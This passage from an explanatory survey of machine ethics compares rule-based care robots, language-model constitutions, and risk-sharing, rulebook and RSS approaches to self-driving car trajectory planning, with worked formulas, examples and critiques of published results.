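| Yes | No | Encourage her | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Yes | Yes | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |

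Under the system's convention, the nurse hears about the problem in only one of the four situations. A patient who has hurt her knee may get encouragement to carry on, and the test would record this as a success.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would distinguish a lack of motivation from a real physical problem before interrupting the session. They expect the robot's ordinary software to deal with severe problems. This is reasonable if that software works well, but it makes the patient's safety depend on software outside the ethical rules.

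The mealtime rule has a similar structure. Its last clause tells the robot to alert the nurse if the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but it follows clauses about being asleep and being in REM sleep, the stage in which most dreaming occurs. If the rule is read in the same way, the robot alerts the nurse at once only if the patient is in REM sleep. If she is awake, it reminds her to eat, and if she is in another stage of sleep, it tries to wake her gently. Those responses may well be adequate, but probably no one intended the alert to depend on whether she is in REM sleep.

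Another of the nine rules seems to contain a simple mistake. When a patient wants privacy in a room that is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may keep the door open, but the rule's final clause tells it to do nothing if it has not yet asked. A robot that followed these words would never ask. This may be only a misprint in the published table. If the working version contained the same mistake, the test could not have caught it, because the expected answers would have contained it too. A person who reads the rule can catch it, which is an advantage of writing rules in words.

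The four outside reviewers who read the rules were all computing academics who had published research on SLEEC rules. De Sanctis and colleagues chose them for their expertise and because they were easy to reach. The team did not interview nurses, physiotherapists or patients, whose views Townsend and colleagues' method was meant to bring in. The reviewers' comments led to changes, including the part of the privacy rule about warm rooms. The reviewers disagreed about the rule on medical data. Two thought withholding data without consent protects the patient's autonomy, while another thought it merely meets a legal requirement. The team adopted the legal interpretation.

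De Sanctis and colleagues call the robot's state "ethics-respectful" when no rule requires it to act, assuming that the rules are complete. They acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically important situation. In a situation the rules don't cover, the robot could behave badly without the system detecting anything to correct.

### Constitutions in plain language

Some robot researchers use plain-language rules instead of formal ones. They give a list of these rules, called a constitution, to a language model that controls the robot or checks its actions. The model interprets the rules, so nobody has to define "undressed" or connect it to a sensor.

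Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests how well written rules with exceptions work. *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used real scenes and hospital injury reports to generate situations that a robot should avoid. Software also wrote constitutions from this kind of material, then amended them by adding qualifications where a rule was too blunt. With the best of these constitutions, the model's judgements matched human ones 84.3% of the time, which was better than with constitutions written by people or with none. A follow-up, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), added video to test whether models notice danger as it develops and step in.

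The results of 84.3% and 750 out of 750 do not show that formal rules work better. ASIMOV compares a model's judgements with those of people, so it tests whether the judgements seem right. The SLEEC@run.time test checks whether software follows its own rules. A system could follow every rule and still do badly on ASIMOV if its rules were poor or did not cover the situations in that test.

A language model also has information that the curtain rule leaves out. It might recognise that a user wrapped in a towel would rather not be seen, or suggest a dressing gown when she is upset, without anyone having to write a clause for either case. This partly addresses the problem of situations that designers did not foresee.

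The drawback is that "unless" no longer has a fixed meaning. The model may let a later exception override an earlier one on some occasions but not others, or respond differently when somebody rewords the request. Engineers can test it on many examples, but they cannot list every combination of conditions as they can for the curtain rule. A model checker also cannot prove from a constitution's fall and fire rules that the robot will always be able to obey both. After an accident, investigators might read the constitution and still be unable to tell which part determined the robot's action.

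A robot could combine the two approaches by using a language model to judge whether the user is dressed and how distressed she is, and a formal rule to decide what to do. Engineers could then prove that the robot never opens the curtains for a user it has classified as undressed and calm, but not that it has classified her correctly.

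## Sharing risk among road users in a car's trajectory planner

A rule with "unless" clauses suits a robot that picks from a few named actions, such as opening the curtains or keeping them closed. But a car approaching a cyclist from behind has many possible paths, some of which differ only by a few centimetres or slightly earlier braking. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (preprint 2022, journal version 2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built ethical principles into the formula that a trajectory planner uses to compare such paths.

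### From certain deaths to chances of injury

A self-driving car can only estimate where other people will be in a second or two and how badly a collision would hurt them. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore work with risk, as Goodall had recommended, and calculate it for each person by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. A trolley-type dilemma, in which the driver knows exactly who will die on each path, is then the extreme case where every probability is 0 or 1. An expert group advising the European Commission also sees dilemmas this way.

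A car cannot refuse all risk, because then it would never move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

### Estimating each person's risk

The planner repeats four steps for as long as the car is driving:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories and works out the risk that each one creates for every road user.
2. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, using checks such as whether the car can physically follow the path and whether the risk is acceptable.
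3. It takes the candidates in the highest level that contains any and scores them with a cost function.
4. It follows the cheapest trajectory for one time step, then starts again.

The planner generates candidate trajectories by combining different sideways shifts with different speeds. A neural network predicts where other road users will be, using the road layout and up to two seconds of their past movement. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives each road user's most likely position and the uncertainty around it. From these, the planner calculates the collision probability, p, which is the probability that the road user will be in the space the car would occupy.

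Harm depends mainly on how suddenly a crash changes a person's speed. For two road users A and B, the planner calculates:

```
Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

H_A  = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 · Δv_A − c_area))
```

Here Δv_A is the change in A's velocity, m_A and m_B are the two masses, v_A and v_B are the speeds before the crash, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The coefficients c0, c1 and c_area come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection.

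Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist weighs 90 kg with her bicycle and is riding at 20 km/h, so the difference in speed is 30 km/h. According to the formula, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

H is the probability of at least a serious injury (grade 3 or above on a standard medical scale). Multiplying it by p gives the probability that a person will be in a collision and suffer such an injury.

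The harm formula contains ethical choices. It ignores property damage and people's age, gender and quality of life. Geisslinger and colleagues also chose not to rank death against a lifelong disabling injury, so once a serious injury is almost certain, H hardly rises as death becomes more likely. In the crash records, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers made the formula symmetrical so that the planner would not favour drivers over the people sitting beside them.

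Both p and H change along a trajectory, but the planner keeps only one number for each person:

```
R_i(u) = the highest value of p × H for person i at any moment of trajectory u
```

A car that stays close to a cyclist for two seconds therefore scores no worse than one that is equally close for a tenth of a second. In his doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) accepts this as an approximation. The planner cannot treat the collision probabilities at successive moments as independent.

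### The maximum acceptable risk

The second step applies a limit called the maximum acceptable risk, R_max. If at least one trajectory stays within the limit, the planner must choose from those that do. For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind. Speed limits and minimum following distances already trade risk against the flow of traffic in a similar way, though without a numerical limit on the risk itself.

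In one simulation, Geisslinger put the car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming lorry traffic. Without a risk limit, the planner overtook because the penalty for driving slowly outweighed the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, the car stayed behind the scooter, even though the planner had no rule about overtaking.

The limit works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. In further experiments, a planner that looked one second ahead instead of two could not properly assess the danger of overtaking. Even two seconds is short, because a car at 50 km/h gains only about 17 metres on a cyclist at 20 km/h in that time.

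For the car's own passengers, the planner first combines the risks from different road users. If one oncoming vehicle poses a risk of 1% and another 2%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98%. The planner does not do this for the cyclist, because the car has too little information about the danger she faces from other road users. A manoeuvre could therefore pass the test even if other vehicles had already put her in more danger than the limit allows.

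The car will exceed R_max if every available trajectory does. It still has to take one of them, so the planner ignores speed and comfort and chooses based only on risk. Geisslinger and colleagues do not say what R_max should be. They think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

### Four principles in one cost function

When acceptable trajectories exist, the planner adds up costs for risk, slow progress and discomfort, and picks the lowest total. The ethical principles are in the risk cost, J_risk. For a trajectory that affects n people:

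```
Average risk:    J_B = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

Equality:        J_E = sum of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs / number of pairs

Maximin:         J_M = (largest H_i)^γ

Responsibility:  J_R = r_1 · R_1 + r_2 · R_2 + … + r_n · R_n

J_risk = w_B · J_B  +  w_E · J_E  +  w_M · J_M  −  (w_B / n) · J_R
```

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each principle counts.

Geisslinger and colleagues call the average-risk term the Bayes principle. It is utilitarian, like Bentham's sum, and does not depend on who bears the risk. The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, so it is zero when everyone's risk is the same.

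Maximin comes from John Rawls and gives priority to whoever would be worst off. In this planner, the maximin term is based on the largest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The other terms take probability into account, and because collisions are usually improbable, the unadjusted harm would far outweigh them. Raising the harm to the power γ, which is at least 1, reduces it. If γ were 5, for example, a harm of 0.6 would count as 0.08.

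The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if she helped to create it. Each r_i is at least 0 and less than 1. It can come from three sources:

- **Breaking a traffic rule.** The planner maps the area that each road user could reach legally. If a possible collision lies outside the cyclist's area, she was responsible for avoiding it.
- **Driving a motor vehicle.** Cars and lorries always get a small r because their mass brings danger into traffic.
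- **Having more room to act.** A driver who runs into the vehicle ahead usually had more ways to prevent the crash.

One aim is to discourage people from stepping in front of a self-driving car on the assumption that it will stop. But the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. Geisslinger and colleagues raise this case and accept that a car will have only limited information. They leave the size of r for each kind of violation to future research.

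The preprint has a misprint in the formula for J_risk. It repeats w_B · J_B, with a minus sign, in place of the responsibility term. As printed, the average risk would cancel out and responsibility would have no effect. The preprint also omits the division by n. The version above is from Geisslinger's dissertation, and it reduces person i's contribution to the average from R_i to (1 − r_i) · R_i.

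The division by n matters ethically. Without it, if two people were present, anyone whose r was above 0.5 would make a negative contribution, so the planner could improve this part of the score by putting her in more danger, which Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to rule out.

### A car and a cyclist

Suppose the car has two ways to pass a cyclist. Trajectory A leaves a narrow gap, while trajectory B leaves a wider one but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. If a collision would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.6, a 15% chance of hitting her on trajectory A gives a risk of 0.09, and a 10% chance on trajectory B gives 0.06. These figures are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

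| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the car's passengers | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Equality, J_E | 0.08 | 0 |
| Largest harm to anyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Trajectory A has the lower average risk, while B spreads risk more equally. Maximin ranks them equally because the largest harm is the same in both, even though the cyclist is more likely to suffer it in A. The choice therefore depends on the weights given to average risk and equality.

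Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights as an example in their paper. For his dissertation, Geisslinger derived weights from an online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions, each offering two ways of dividing risk between two unnamed people. The average answers gave weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Most respondents were men in their twenties, and Germans were heavily over-represented.

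The next table adds the weighted costs for average risk and equality. It omits maximin, which adds the same amount to both trajectories.

| Weights | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 0.050 | 0.060 | A |
| Equal weights of one-third | 0.043 | 0.020 | B |
| Survey weights | 0.036 | 0.032 | B |

The planner chooses A only if the weight on equality is less than one-eighth of the weight on average risk.

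Accounting for responsibility can reverse this choice. Suppose the cyclist has broken a traffic rule and the planner sets her r at 0.6. With the survey weights, the costs become 0.0218 for A and 0.0223 for B, so the car now takes the narrow gap, which raises her chance of being hit from 10% to 15%.

The maximum acceptable risk can rule out a trajectory before the planner applies the weights. If R_max were 0.07, the cyclist's risk of 0.09 would rule out A, regardless of what she had done. In this respect, the limit protects an individual more firmly than the equality principle does.

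### What happened in 2,000 simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public library of driving problems for researchers. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimises only the risk to the car, and a "standard" one, which does not consider risk at all.

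In a comparison of the 100 highest risks that each planner created for each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed vulnerable road users to much lower risks than the selfish one did, while the car's own risks were similar. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than the car's passengers, because a collision does them more harm.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table gives the total harm across all simulated crashes. H is a probability of serious injury, so a total of 15 means roughly 15 serious injuries. The column for other vehicles subtracts the dissertation's figure for vulnerable road users from its figure for all other road users.

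| Planner | The car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56% and increased harm to the car's passengers by 6%. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from vulnerable road users to the car. But harm to people in other vehicles also rose, by about a third, and in absolute terms this increase was roughly twice as large as the increase for the car's passengers. There were few crashes, so a handful of them could account for this result.

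Most of the reduction in total harm came from considering risk at all. The selfish planner's total harm was just over half the standard planner's and only 0.33 higher than the ethical planner's. A company that cared only about its passengers would therefore have a good reason to calculate risk but no reason to share it fairly.

Combining the principles achieved little more than using average risk alone. The average-risk planner caused less total harm than the combined planner, with less to the car and other vehicles and only slightly more to vulnerable road users. Much of the protection for cyclists and pedestrians seems to come from the harm formula, which already accounts for their greater injuries in a crash. Equality alone protected them best but caused much more harm to the car. Maximin alone did almost as badly as ignoring risk, perhaps because it disregards probability and so gives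 too much weight to unlikely collisions.

Adding a maximum acceptable risk helped more than the choice between selfish and ethical weights. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a stricter limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this difference to the simulations, in which other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a car that slows down to avoid risk may be hit from behind.

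### The limits of the simulations

The fixed traffic also prevented any test of the responsibility principle. Other drivers never reacted to the car, so the car alone was always responsible for avoiding a collision.

The risk figures are also incomplete because they account for uncertainty about where other people will go but not for errors in detecting them or in estimating the car's position.

The predictions may also be unreliable. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network for a later planner and found that the network often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments ahead. They replaced any prediction that exceeded a limit on acceleration with a simpler calculation. If the network made similar errors in the Munich simulations, the ethical planner sometimes distributed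 risks that it had miscalculated.

The comparison bears on whether ethical principles work better than a sensible default, a question the Andersons left open. It does not settle the question, because neither rival had a simple safety margin for vulnerable people, such as always leaving a cyclist at least a metre and a half. Such a margin might have achieved much of the same reduction in harm.

When the journal version appeared, the researchers' university, TUM (2023), said they had validated the software only in simulation and would next test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR. The published code would need to run much faster to control a car in traffic. According to the instructions for TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all the scenarios, ten at a time, takes about 48 hours, or roughly 14 minutes per scenario.

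### When the principles oppose each other

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the criticism is that some of the principles have been taken out of context and may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Maximin could be an example of the first problem. Rawls proposed it for the basic institutions of a society, where it concerns people's prospects over a whole life, while the planner applies it to the largest injury in the next two seconds. A cyclist in momentary danger is not necessarily among the worst-off in Rawls's sense.

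Geisslinger's own examples confirm the second problem. He uses three imaginary choices between two people's risks to explain why no single principle is enough.

| Option A | Option B | Favours A | Favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, and the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Average risk | Equality, maximin |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, and the other is safe | Equality | Average risk, maximin |
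| Both are certain to be hurt, with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Maximin | Average risk, equality |

Geisslinger thinks many people would choose B each time, which he takes as a reason to combine the principles. In the middle row, following the equality principle alone would mean maiming two people to avoid a tiny difference in risk. Combining equality with the other principles is meant to prevent such results.

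Geisslinger compared the trajectories that each principle would choose in the 2,000 scenarios. They were often similar, but every pair of principles had scenarios in which the chosen positions two seconds ahead differed by more than 10 metres on average. With a difference that large, the car could brake behind a cyclist under one principle and pass her under the other.

The planner's principles can conflict without making it a bad planner. Ross's duties also conflict, as do autonomy and beneficence when a patient refuses a tablet. The planner at least makes the conflict visible and resolves it the same way each time. The harder problem is that adding the principles together with equal weights does not always give sensible answers.

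Consider a third way to pass the cyclist, trajectory C, with a risk of 0.01 to the car's passengers and 0.06 to the cyclist. Compared with B, it is just as safe for the cyclist and much safer for the passengers, so nobody has a reason to object to it. Yet with equal weights, and the same largest harm in both, the formula prefers B:

```
C:  (0.035 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.028
B:  (0.060 + 0.00) / 3 = 0.020
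```

The planner would make the passengers six times less safe without helping anyone, because that would make the risks equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this formula, the problem arises whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on average risk, however many people are present. The survey weights avoid it, since the weight on equality (0.12) is less than half the weight on average risk (0.53), and with them the planner chooses C. But the problem could return if the weights came from a person whose answers favoured equality more, and Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that different countries, cultures or individuals might want different weights.

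This result follows from the formula, but the published simulations don't show how often a car would face such a choice. A designer could prevent it by discarding any trajectory that is worse for someone than another available trajectory without being better for anyone. Other planners encode some ethical demands as fixed constraints, which no weight can override.

### Risk from the other road user's side

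In a February 2026 paper, Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, arguing that the Munich planner assesses risk only from the car's perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and pulls in front. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and has determined that the manoeuvre is safe. The other driver has barely seen the car and cannot tell what it will do next, so for her the same manoeuvre is risky.

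They also say that the Munich planner does not account for one party being hurt more than the other. This seems too strong, because the planner's harm formula gives very different results for a cyclist and a car. But they are right about uncertainty, because the planner accounts for how well the car can predict the cyclist but not how well the cyclist can predict the car.

Their own planner estimates both. For each other road user o, it calculates the risk that o poses to the car and the risk that the car poses to o, as seen from o's side. It then minimises one of three costs:

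```
Egoistic:    J_e = (w_R / N) × sum over o and n of  γ(n) × (risk to the car from o)

Altruistic:  J_a = (w_R / N) × sum over o and n of  γ(n) × (risk to o from the car)

Collective:  J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2
```

N is the number of other road users, and n counts the time steps ahead. The weight w_R balances risk against keeping to the planned route and speed, and γ(n) adjusts how much each future time step counts. (This γ is unrelated to the exponent in the maximin formula.) This planner adds up risk over the whole planning period, whereas the Munich planner keeps only the most dangerous moment, so staying close to somebody for longer increases the total here.

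The researchers tested 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on an American motorway. Nobody yet has a good model of what other drivers expect a car to do, so the researchers set that uncertainty by hand at three levels. They ran each scenario seven times, with one egoistic run, three using the altruistic cost function and three using the collective one.

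In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers' uncertainty about its behavior was low. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them. At a T-junction, the egoistic planner pulled out in front of an approaching vehicle, while the collective planner waited for it.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty, and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put the car in considerable danger and did not reliably make other people much safer than the collective planner did.

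These percentages measure the same kind of cost that the planner was trying to minimise, so some improvement was to be expected. They do not measure reductions in crashes or injuries. Part of the cost depends on values the researchers chose for how uncertain other drivers are. As in the Munich tests, the other traffic did not react. The scenarios also mostly involved cars meeting other vehicles, so they offer little evidence about cyclists and pedestrians.

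The blind-spot example also raises the question of what counts as risk. If the manoeuvre really is safe, the other driver is alarmed but not endangered. Alarming people is still a reason to drive differently, partly because a startled driver may swerve. But adding alarm and danger into a single total treats them as interchangeable, and a planner could then choose a slightly more dangerous manoeuvre to avoid frightening people.

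The collective planner avoids the conflict between principles because it has only one. The car estimates each person's risk, and the collective cost is the sum of those estimates. This is the average-risk principle with better information about how the situation looks to other road users. The cost has no term for equality, the worst-off person or responsibility, so it provides no way to decide when any of them should outweigh the total.

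This leaves out how risk is divided among road users, as the example of the car and the cyclist shows. If the risks of 0.01 and 0.09 already took the cyclist's view into account, the collective cost of trajectory A would be proportional to 0.10 and that of B to 0.12. The car would choose A, and the cyclist would bear nine-tenths of the risk.

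## Traffic rules, priorities and human reasons in ordinary driving

A planner that adds up weighted risks can trade any aim for any other if the weights favour it. To rule out certain trades, some engineers turn duties into fixed limits or rank the car's aims so that a lower one never outweighs a higher one. A group at Delft University of Technology instead checks the car's driving against the reasons of the people it affects.

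### Duties as limits, other aims as costs

Many self-driving vehicles use model predictive control. Several times a second, the controller uses a model of the car's motion to predict what different combinations of steering, braking and acceleration would do over the next few seconds. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first step and starts again:

```
Minimise    the total cost over the next few seconds
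such that   the car moves as its physical model predicts
            steering, braking and acceleration stay within the car's abilities
            every other constraint holds
```

Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control*, drew on moral theory to treat duties as hard constraints and other aims as costs to minimize.

In Goodall's example, a car waits behind a fallen branch because it treats the double yellow line as a constraint. If the car instead assigns a penalty to crossing the line, it crosses when that penalty is lower than the penalty for waiting. If the penalties are 10 for each second over the line and 1 for each second of waiting, a four-second detour has a penalty of 40, so crossing is worthwhile when the branch will be there for more than 40 seconds.

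However, a controller that looks only five seconds ahead never assigns waiting a penalty above 5, so it would never cross the solid line. Cutting the penalty for crossing to 1 a second solves this, but the car would then cross to save five seconds. Alternatively, the software could keep count of the time already lost.

Constraints cause a different problem when no available action satisfies them. If a child runs out too close for the car to stop, the constraint "never hit anyone" rules out every option, including braking hard, which would at least reduce her injuries.

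### Strict orders of priority

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a controller, published by Wang, Huang, Khajepour and colleagues in 2020, that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk of collision for each in turn. The ranking is lexicographic, which means it works like the order of words in a dictionary. A lower-priority road user affects the choice only when the options are equally good for everyone ranked higher, just as the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

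The Engineer, a trade magazine, reported on a similar algorithm from Waterloo, Khajepour's university in Canada. The algorithm is for crashes that the car can no longer avoid. Its first rule is not to hit pedestrians. It then compares speeds, angles, masses and vehicle types to find the least serious outcome.

The table shows two choices a car might face behind a cyclist. The risks are invented and are expressed as serious injuries per million manoeuvres. The strict order puts the cyclist's risk first, the passengers' risk second and delay last. The weighted sum counts all risks equally and treats five seconds of delay as equal to a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury.

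| Choice | Option | Cyclist's risk | Passengers' risk | Delay | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Pass with a narrow gap | 10 | 1 | None | 11 |
| First | Stay behind | 2 | 1 | 60 seconds | 15 |
| Second | Pass with a medium gap | 10 | 10 | None | 20 |
| Second | Pass with a wide gap | 9 | 200 | None | 209 |

In the first choice, the weighted sum lets the car endanger the cyclist to save a minute. The strict order would keep the car behind her even if the delay were an hour. Many people would think this is right, because she gains nothing from the passengers arriving on time.

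In the second choice, the strict order requires the wide gap. This lowers the cyclist's risk by one in a million but raises the passengers' risk by 190 in a million, which is hard to defend.

Designers can avoid this by ignoring small risks. If the first rule counts only the part of the cyclist's risk above 10 in a million, the medium and wide gaps tie on that rule, and the car takes the medium gap because it is safer for the passengers. But the same allowance also changes the first choice. The narrow gap now ties with staying behind, and the passengers' risk is the same in both, so the car takes the narrow gap to avoid delay. The size of the allowance determines how much risk the car may impose on the cyclist to save time.

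A weighted sum can imitate a strict order if the weights are far enough apart, and *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses an adjustable sum for this purpose. The match is never exact when risk varies continuously, because a large difference in a lower aim can still outweigh a tiny difference in the top one, which would be an improvement in the second choice above.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a more flexible kind of ranking, which they used on cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule in their system is a function that gives every possible outcome a score, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations.

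A useful rule distinguishes serious violations from slight ones. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could measure how long the car exceeds it. A rule against hitting people could measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Such rules don't absolutely forbid any outcome, so if a child runs out too late for the car to avoid a collision, the car would still brake to reduce the impact.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking that may be incomplete. It compares two outcomes, x and y, as follows:

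```
x is at least as good as y if,
for every rule that x violates more than y does,
some higher-ranked rule exists that x violates less than y does.
```

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four paths for a car that meets an obstacle in its lane.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle? | Crosses the lane line? | Too close to the obstacle? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
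| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Everyone involved might agree that getting past the obstacle matters most and path length least. That puts path a last and c ahead of d, but it doesn't settle whether b is better than c, because nobody has ranked staying in lane against keeping a safe distance. The car squeezes past on path b if staying in lane ranks higher, and crosses the line on path c if distance does. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on the planning system of their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle, and the planned path changed accordingly.

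They see the gaps in the ranking as an advantage. A country could fix the priorities that matter most and let manufacturers fill in the rest, as long as the additions never reverse an official priority. Two rules of equal rank can also be merged into one weighted sum, so a rulebook can still contain weights. In another of their tests, a lane change near a junction, adjusting one such weight changed the car's path.

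In 2019 the company's software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, with one for not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered every other priority open to discussion.

They also suggest that a car could safely learn details such as the minimum distance from an obstacle by observing local drivers, because the safety rules rank higher. This works for a parked van, but the distance from a cyclist affects safety, and a car that learned it from careless drivers would pass too close.

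### Not causing a collision

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, comes from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted minimum safety requirements that every self-driving car must meet and that others could verify. RSS says when a car's own conduct would make it responsible for a crash. For one road user following another, the car must keep at least this gap:

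```
gap = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)
```

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car may have a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car may brake as hard as b_max. If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake.

A car travelling at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 20 km/h needs a gap of at least about 32 metres. This assumes that the car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the cyclist brakes at no more than 6 m/s². If the car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls to about 23 metres. These values are illustrative, and setting them depends partly on technical facts and partly on a decision about which emergencies the car must be ready for.

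*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following a formal version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) do not collide in the direction of travel. The guarantee depends on everyone behaving as the model assumes, so it can fail if, for example, a cyclist hits a wall and stops much faster than the assumed braking limit allows.

Whether RSS is an ethical standard depends on how much drivers are ethically required to do. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) treats RSS as a set of social norms that require drivers to avoid aggressive driving but permit them to drive assertively. What counts as aggressive depends on what a particular society accepts. On this view, RSS specifies exactly what the ordinary duty not to harm others requires on the road.

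Goodall rejected a similar idea in 2014, three years before RSS appeared. Replying to the claim that automated cars would rarely be responsible for a crash, he argued that a car that isn't liable has not necessarily behaved ethically, and that a car should also protect people at fault. RSS partly meets this objection, because it requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

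The disagreement remains when avoiding one crash would mean causing another. Censi and colleagues set up such a case. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), one driving the wrong way in the car's lane and the other driving correctly in the opposite lane. The car cannot stop in time. When the rulebook ranked all collisions equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and reduced the impact speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

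Censi and colleagues say that this second rulebook fully captures the idea behind RSS. One could defend it on the grounds that people who keep to their own lane should not be hit because of someone else's mistake, or object that avoiding blame is a poor reason for a harder crash. The example covers only impact speed, so it does not show which choice would injure people more.

RSS also does little to distinguish between levels of risk within its limits. Two ways of passing a cyclist may both comply even though one is much more dangerous for her. A car that only obeys these limits is an implicit ethical agent, since it does not have to compare one person's interests with another's.

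### What experts said about passing a cyclist

The idea of meaningful human control began in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a general theory, under which people can control a vehicle without steering it if two conditions are met. The tracking condition requires a machine's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as their values, plans and intentions. The tracing condition requires that responsibility for that behaviour can be traced to someone who understands the system and can answer for it.

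In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles to find out which reasons a car should track. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The interviews produced 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, efficiency, comfort and respect for local customs.

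The specialists then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The car may not cross the double yellow lines, and no safe passing zone is visible, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

The only specialist who explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in law. The paper cites six who thought it should overtake. They argued that hanging back would disturb the cyclist, frustrate the passenger and hold up traffic, which could create new dangers. Others predicted that the human driver would take over and overtake anyway. One pointed out that British law lets drivers cross the line to pass a cyclist going slower than 10 mph, so in some places the conflict with the law may not arise.

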